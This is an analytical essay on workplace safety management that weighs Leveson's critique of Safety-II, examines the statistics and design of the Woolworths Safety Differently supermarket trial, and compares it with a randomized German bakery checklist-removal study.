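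Most of the changes made the work more uniform, and Roos and colleagues admit that this is closer to Safety-I. They left some variation alone, such as how often residents spoke with other professionals, which ranged from 3 to 22 times per patient. The staff could not say whether this variation was a problem or a proper response to harder cases. The project shows how Safety-I and Safety-II can work together, with staff looking at ordinary work to find a good practice and then standardizing it.

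### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who edited the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering* with Hollnagel and Woods, thinks Safety-II is a step backward. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a straw man. In 40 years of safety engineering, she has never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything, and she knows of no industry that manages safety the way Hollnagel describes. For some 70 years, aerospace and defense engineers have been looking for hazards before accidents happen. She also accuses Hollnagel of confusing workplace safety with the safety of products and engineered systems, though the two have different histories and methods.

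Leveson is right that "reactive" is a poor description of Safety-I. Hollnagel himself includes responses to unacceptable risks in it, and a company that assesses a risk in advance is acting before an accident happens. But other parts of his description are better supported. In *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, Leveson says that traditional safety engineering does explain accidents as linear chains of failures, and that workplace safety has focused too much on workers' behavior and too little on design. Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, most of whom checked compliance, wrote procedures and investigated accidents, although most also assessed risks. Workplace safety is Dekker's main subject, so the straw-man objection weakens Hollnagel's claims about safety in general more than it weakens Dekker's complaint.

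Leveson's other objection is that "going right" has no definite meaning until someone names the hazards. A chemical plant can be "going right" in the sense that it meets its daily quota while it releases toxic chemicals, and production and pollution can even rise together. If Hollnagel defined "going right" as having no accident, his claim that it matters more for things to go right than not to go wrong would be empty, because the two would be the same thing. Leveson's example is car brakes, for which stopping in time is the same event as not failing to stop in time.

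Her alternative, which she calls Safety-III, starts from the losses that a system's stakeholders consider unacceptable. Engineers identify the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to those losses, and design the whole system, including its management and regulation, to eliminate or control them. Like Hollnagel, she rejects the search for a single root cause. But she thinks people can adapt only if the design gives them timely information and a way to act on it. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant were highly trained, but they lacked both after the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement.

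Provan and colleagues give the best reply to the chemical plant example. They define safety as a system's ability to perform its intended purpose "whilst preventing harm to persons." By that definition, a plant that poisons its neighbors is not going right, however much it produces. The reply works, but accepting it means accepting most of Leveson's point, because applying the definition requires working out what could cause the harm.

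Leveson goes too far, though, when she says that investigators already know why things usually go right because engineers designed the devices and trained the people, since nobody designed the secretary's checklist. One of her own cases suggests what studying ordinary work could add. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery because patients in similar cases had never needed it. This operation was new to the hospital and did require the drug, but nobody had told the nurse, the handoff between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and everyone assumed that someone else was responsible. The hospital did a full investigation only after three such incidents. Someone who watched a few routine handoffs could have noticed the gap earlier, but only if they knew which omissions could hurt a patient.

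## What the field trials found

The most detailed evidence on Safety Differently comes from a trial in 30 Woolworths supermarkets in Queensland, Australia. Michelle Oberg, a doctoral student whom Dekker supervised at Griffith University, led the trial and reported the results to the company in *The Woolworths Project*. Lost-time injuries fell in stores that dropped most of their safety rules and also took part in workshops on Safety Differently. Oberg reports no such fall in stores that only dropped the rules, although Dekker has presented the trial as a story about removing them.

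### The Woolworths trial

Woolworths' injury figures had not improved for five years and had begun to get worse. Staff described how the company introduced safety programs as "launch and leave," because nobody went back to see whether the programs worked. When Dekker asked a room of managers and safety staff why they didn't drop the rules and let people do their jobs, a member of the national safety team suggested trying it.

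After a pilot in seven stores, the researchers divided 30 stores into three groups of ten. They collected data from September 2015 to October 2016.

| Group | Company safety rules | Workshops and change management | Reported change in lost-time injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Kept | No | No significant fall reported |
| Local Ownership | Removed | No | No significant fall reported |
| Ownership and Engagement | Removed | Yes | Significant fall |

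The stores in the second and third groups could drop every safety process, procedure and rule that state or federal law did not require. That included much of the "safety pack," a monthly bundle of department checklists, team talks and legally required tasks such as fire evacuation. Store managers had to chase their staff for the dates and signatures the pack needed. Nineteen of the 20 stores that could stop using the pack did so.

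In the third group, each store's leaders also went to three workshops during the trial. The researchers used these to teach a different way of thinking about safety, help the leaders manage the change, and track what the leaders did and believed.

Oberg and a research assistant gathered 546 staff surveys, 550 emails from store managers and 270 observations of people at work, as well as material from the 30 workshops. Woolworths supplied its injury and incident records for the year of the trial and the year before.

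Some of what staff said supports Dekker's complaint about bureaucracy. A common answer was "I just follow the rules and do what I'm told." One store had asked for its large milk delivery to be split into two loads, because the crates caused congestion and people had already had accidents. The company refused because the order was 30 crates short of the minimum for a split. Staff knew what was wrong but had no authority to fix it, so another checklist would not have helped.

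Most managers in the stores without the rules said they now spent more time working with their teams on safety. They coached more than managers in the control stores did, and their staff rated them higher at empowering people. They also asked the company's safety specialists for advice more often, and believed head office dealt with their repair requests faster. One store decided its box cutters were badly made and got to try different knives.

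Staff in the workshop group rated their control over safety significantly higher than staff in the other two groups. At the first workshop, leaders had said things like "There is nothing you can do about safety." Nine months later, they thought time was the only thing they could not control.

These answers are encouraging but hard to interpret. The researchers surveyed the trial stores halfway through and at the end, but not at the start, so the groups may have differed before anyone removed a rule. The leaders at the last workshop had also spent months hearing the case for local control from the same people who then questioned them. Control stores reported a stronger focus on compliance, which confirmed that the other stores had dropped their compliance work but did not show which stores were safer.

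### The fall in injuries

Oberg reports a p-value of 0.03 and an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.86 for the fall in lost-time injuries. The p-value means that if nothing had really changed, a result at least this large would appear about 3 times in 100. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individual stores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

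The researchers compared each group's records for the year before the trial with those for the year of the trial, but Oberg does not say which statistical test produced these figures. For a standard comparison of two groups, the test statistic is

t = d × √(n₁n₂ ÷ (n₁ + n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stores. Ten workshop stores against ten control stores gives t = 1.92 and a two-sided p-value of about .07, which most researchers would not call significant. Ten workshop stores against the other 20 gives about .03. Comparing the workshop stores only with their own previous year could also give a figure near .03, and Oberg's chart of lost-time injuries does set one year beside the next. In that case the control stores played no part in the test.

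The injury counts were also small. The chart's scale, apparently in injuries per store, stops at 3, so the ten stores probably had fewer than 30 injuries in a year. If they had 20 one year and 10 the next, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

Oberg does not describe random assignment, and her lists of stores suggest that the researchers assigned stores to groups by district. The workshop stores are mostly in Brisbane's outer southern and southwestern suburbs, such as Jimboomba and Springfield. Many of the stores that only removed rules are closer to the city, and the control stores cluster around Sunnybank and Springwood. A new area manager or a local hiring problem could affect most of one group and none of another. The p-value does not account for this because its calculation assumes that the stores are independent.

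Oberg considers whether injuries fell simply because the stores were getting more attention. She replies that the researchers did the same surveys, emails and observations everywhere, so their attention should have helped every group. But only one group had the three workshops with store leaders, which also focused a great deal of attention on safety. Company safety specialists also did more than their normal job to support the stores without the rules. Her reply therefore addresses the effect of the researchers' presence but leaves open the effect of the workshops.

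She also considers whether the workshop stores reported a smaller share of their injuries. She calls this plausible but says the researchers noticed no such change over the 12 months. Store managers had a reason to keep the count low, since one complained about losing part of a bonus over incidents that a manager might not have been able to influence. A manager can also lower the count without hiding an injury. If an injured shelf stacker spends the next week on light duties instead of at home, the injury may not count as a lost-time injury.

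In the 2020 paper *Safety after neoliberalism*, Dekker recommends workers' compensation figures as more trustworthy than the injury rates that companies report. The trial relied on Woolworths' own tracking system, and a check against compensation claims would have helped.

Lost-time injuries were still a reasonable outcome to measure, even though Dekker tells companies to stop counting them. A count that is useless for judging one manager can be informative when comparing groups, if all the groups report in the same way. But Safety Differently is supposed to change how people report. If the workshops made staff more open about injuries, the true number may have fallen by more than the recorded number.

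### What caused the fall, if it was real

Even if the fall was real, it would be weak support for removing rules, because the stores that removed the same rules without workshops had no fall that Oberg reports as significant. Perhaps the workshops alone caused it, or perhaps managers need help before they can use their new freedom. To find out, the researchers would have needed a fourth group that kept its rules and had the workshops.

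The results also do not show that the workshops made the difference. A significant result in one group but not in the other does not establish that the two groups differ, especially with so few injuries, and Oberg does not report a direct comparison between them.

The trial did not show that removing the rules was harmless, either. Oberg gives no separate injury figures for the stores that only removed rules. If their injuries had risen from 20 to 30, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five, so a trial of this size could easily miss a 50% increase. The stores also kept every rule the law required, and supermarkets have few of the hazards that kill people in mines or chemical plants.

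The trial gives better evidence that the safety pack was a poor use of time. Nearly every manager who could drop it did so, and managers across all three groups saw little value in it. But even Oberg recommended that Woolworths keep a shorter pack for team talks and ideas from staff, and move the administrative and legal parts into the audit that store managers already did themselves. She also wanted more workshops and coaching training for the safety specialists.

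Woolworths paid for Oberg's doctoral scholarship, and her principal supervisor had invented the program she was testing. Both facts are good reasons to want the injury counts for each store, though neither makes the result wrong. In 2017 the Safety on Tap podcast page *The evidence is in less safety probably is more safety* described her doctorate as almost complete. The injury result still appears to rest on the report to Woolworths, and a journal article or replication is hard to find.

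### How Dekker tells it

In his description of the 2017 film, Dekker calls the Woolworths trial "a randomized controlled trial." By his account, the company took "everything related to safety" out of a group of stores and told each manager not to hurt anyone. He says injuries went down, innovations went up, and one of the stores won the annual safety prize.

This account is much more appealing than the one in Oberg's report, but it leaves out the legal rules that every store kept and the workshops, which were the only difference between the group with the significant fall and the group without one. The prize concerns only one store, so it is weak evidence about the others.

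Dekker makes a similar case in *The Safety Anarchist*. According to the consultancy JMJ (2018), which reviewed the book warmly, he says he kept the Hawthorne effect from contributing to the trial's success. The Hawthorne effect occurs when people change how they work because someone is studying them. Oberg is more careful, saying that the researchers cannot prove the intervention caused the fall, though she considers it the likely explanation.

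Dekker writes in his 2020 paper that the Woolworths trial depended on regulators agreeing to stop asking for proof that the company followed safety measures it had imposed on itself. This would matter to any company thinking of copying the trial, because where an inspector holds a company to its own procedures, a manager who drops one takes a legal risk as well as a safety risk.

### Other companies

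The film also covers an oil and gas company and a health service. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Safety Differently the movie reviewed* (2017) welcomed the film because supporters had long needed case studies and it had been hard to see how to put the theory into practice.

Origin Energy, the oil and gas company, cut its safety management system by 90%, reduced its central safety staff and required less paperwork from engineers in the field. Queensland Health sent simulation experts around the state to rehearse the work with local staff and ask them what they needed, instead of gathering staff in one place to tell them how to do a procedure.

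Dekker calls the safety outcomes in these organizations "impressive" but gives no figures. The 90% measures how much of its safety system Origin removed, not whether that system was good. In the 2020 paper, he lists cutting a safety system to a tenth of its size among the program's successes and cites the film as his source.

Origin's cuts may well have been sensible. In 2020 its former head of safety gave a talk for the state regulator, WorkSafe Queensland, on removing clutter without affecting legal compliance or certification (*Safety clutter and what to do about it*). But the film contains no data on whether fewer people got hurt afterward. On his website, Sidney Dekker presents a later film about another organization's "successful adoption" of the program, also without data.

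Laing O'Rourke, the construction company that launched Mission Zero in 2010, later gave up the zero slogan. Cooper cites a comparison of British construction companies with and without such a policy, which found a difference of one serious accident over four years. So dropping the slogan alone probably changes little, and measuring the effect of the company's other changes would require a separate study.

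Success stories of this kind are also easy to find for programs that Dekker rejects. JMJ sells an approach called Incident and Injury-Free. The firm's reviewer, who says he and Dekker have argued about it, describes an oil and gas project in Saudi Arabia where risk assessments had predicted more than 20 deaths. The project used JMJ's approach and finished with none. A supporter of Safety Differently would surely ask how good the prediction was and what else the project did, and the same questions apply to Origin.

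### Cooper's objection on evidence

Cooper argued in 2020 that no published, peer-reviewed study had shown whether any part of Safety Differently or Safety-II works in practice. He cited two reviews of resilience engineering. One covered 472 publications and, by his account, reported none that showed an effect on safety performance. The other covered 46 works on safety management and found that quantitative studies of whether the approach is useful were "entirely missing." Cooper was partly answering a claim by Green, an advocate of the program, that "no-one approaches safety with more scientific rigor than the Safety Differently community."

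The Woolworths trial does not refute Cooper's main claim, since Oberg wrote it up for the company and not for a journal. Cooper cites *The Safety Anarchist*, which retells the trial, but he never discusses the trial himself. He goes too far in saying there is "literally no empirical evidence" for these ideas in safety management, because Oberg's report is empirical evidence, although it is weak.

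A lack of studies also doesn't show that the program fails. Cooper points out that conventional safety management has decades of research behind it, while admitting that some of it "leaves much to be desired." But research supporting safety management systems in general does not show that a particular company needs a particular safety form. A supermarket manager could accept all of that research and still have no reason to believe that the produce department's monthly checklist prevents injuries.

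Dekker had offered an explanation for the missing studies in the 2020 paper, some months before Cooper's paper appeared. He says that successes in decluttering and decentralizing safety seldom meet the criteria for published evidence because they come from practical experience. That is a fair explanation for Origin, where managers were running a company rather than an experiment, but not for Woolworths, where university researchers had ethics approval, a control group and two years of injury records.

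Cooper would also like to see a study that follows more than 30 companies for several years before and after they adopted these ideas, and matches them with similar companies that had not. This would be a much better test than ten stores in one district, but researchers would still have to work out what each company had actually changed.

Research since 2020 has partly answered the objection. The Dutch emergency department study of 2025 showed that staff can use Safety-II to change how they work, though it did not test whether patients were safer. The strongest evidence on removing paperwork comes from outside the program. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) studied a large German bakery chain where many workers disliked the checklists managers used to monitor them. The researchers asked workers and managers how valuable each checklist was and how much time it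 took. The company then removed two of the worst-rated checklists in a randomly chosen half of its stores.

In the stores without the checklists, sales rose and far fewer managers left, while measurable workplace problems did not increase. Because the company chose the stores at random, Friebel and colleagues can attribute these differences to removing the checklists with much more confidence than Oberg could have about the effects of removing rules. They were not testing Safety Differently, and bakery shops carry little risk of fatal accidents. But they asked staff which forms were useless, removed two of them in some stores and watched for trouble. This is very close to what Dekker means by a micro-experiment, and much closer than removing every rule not required by law.
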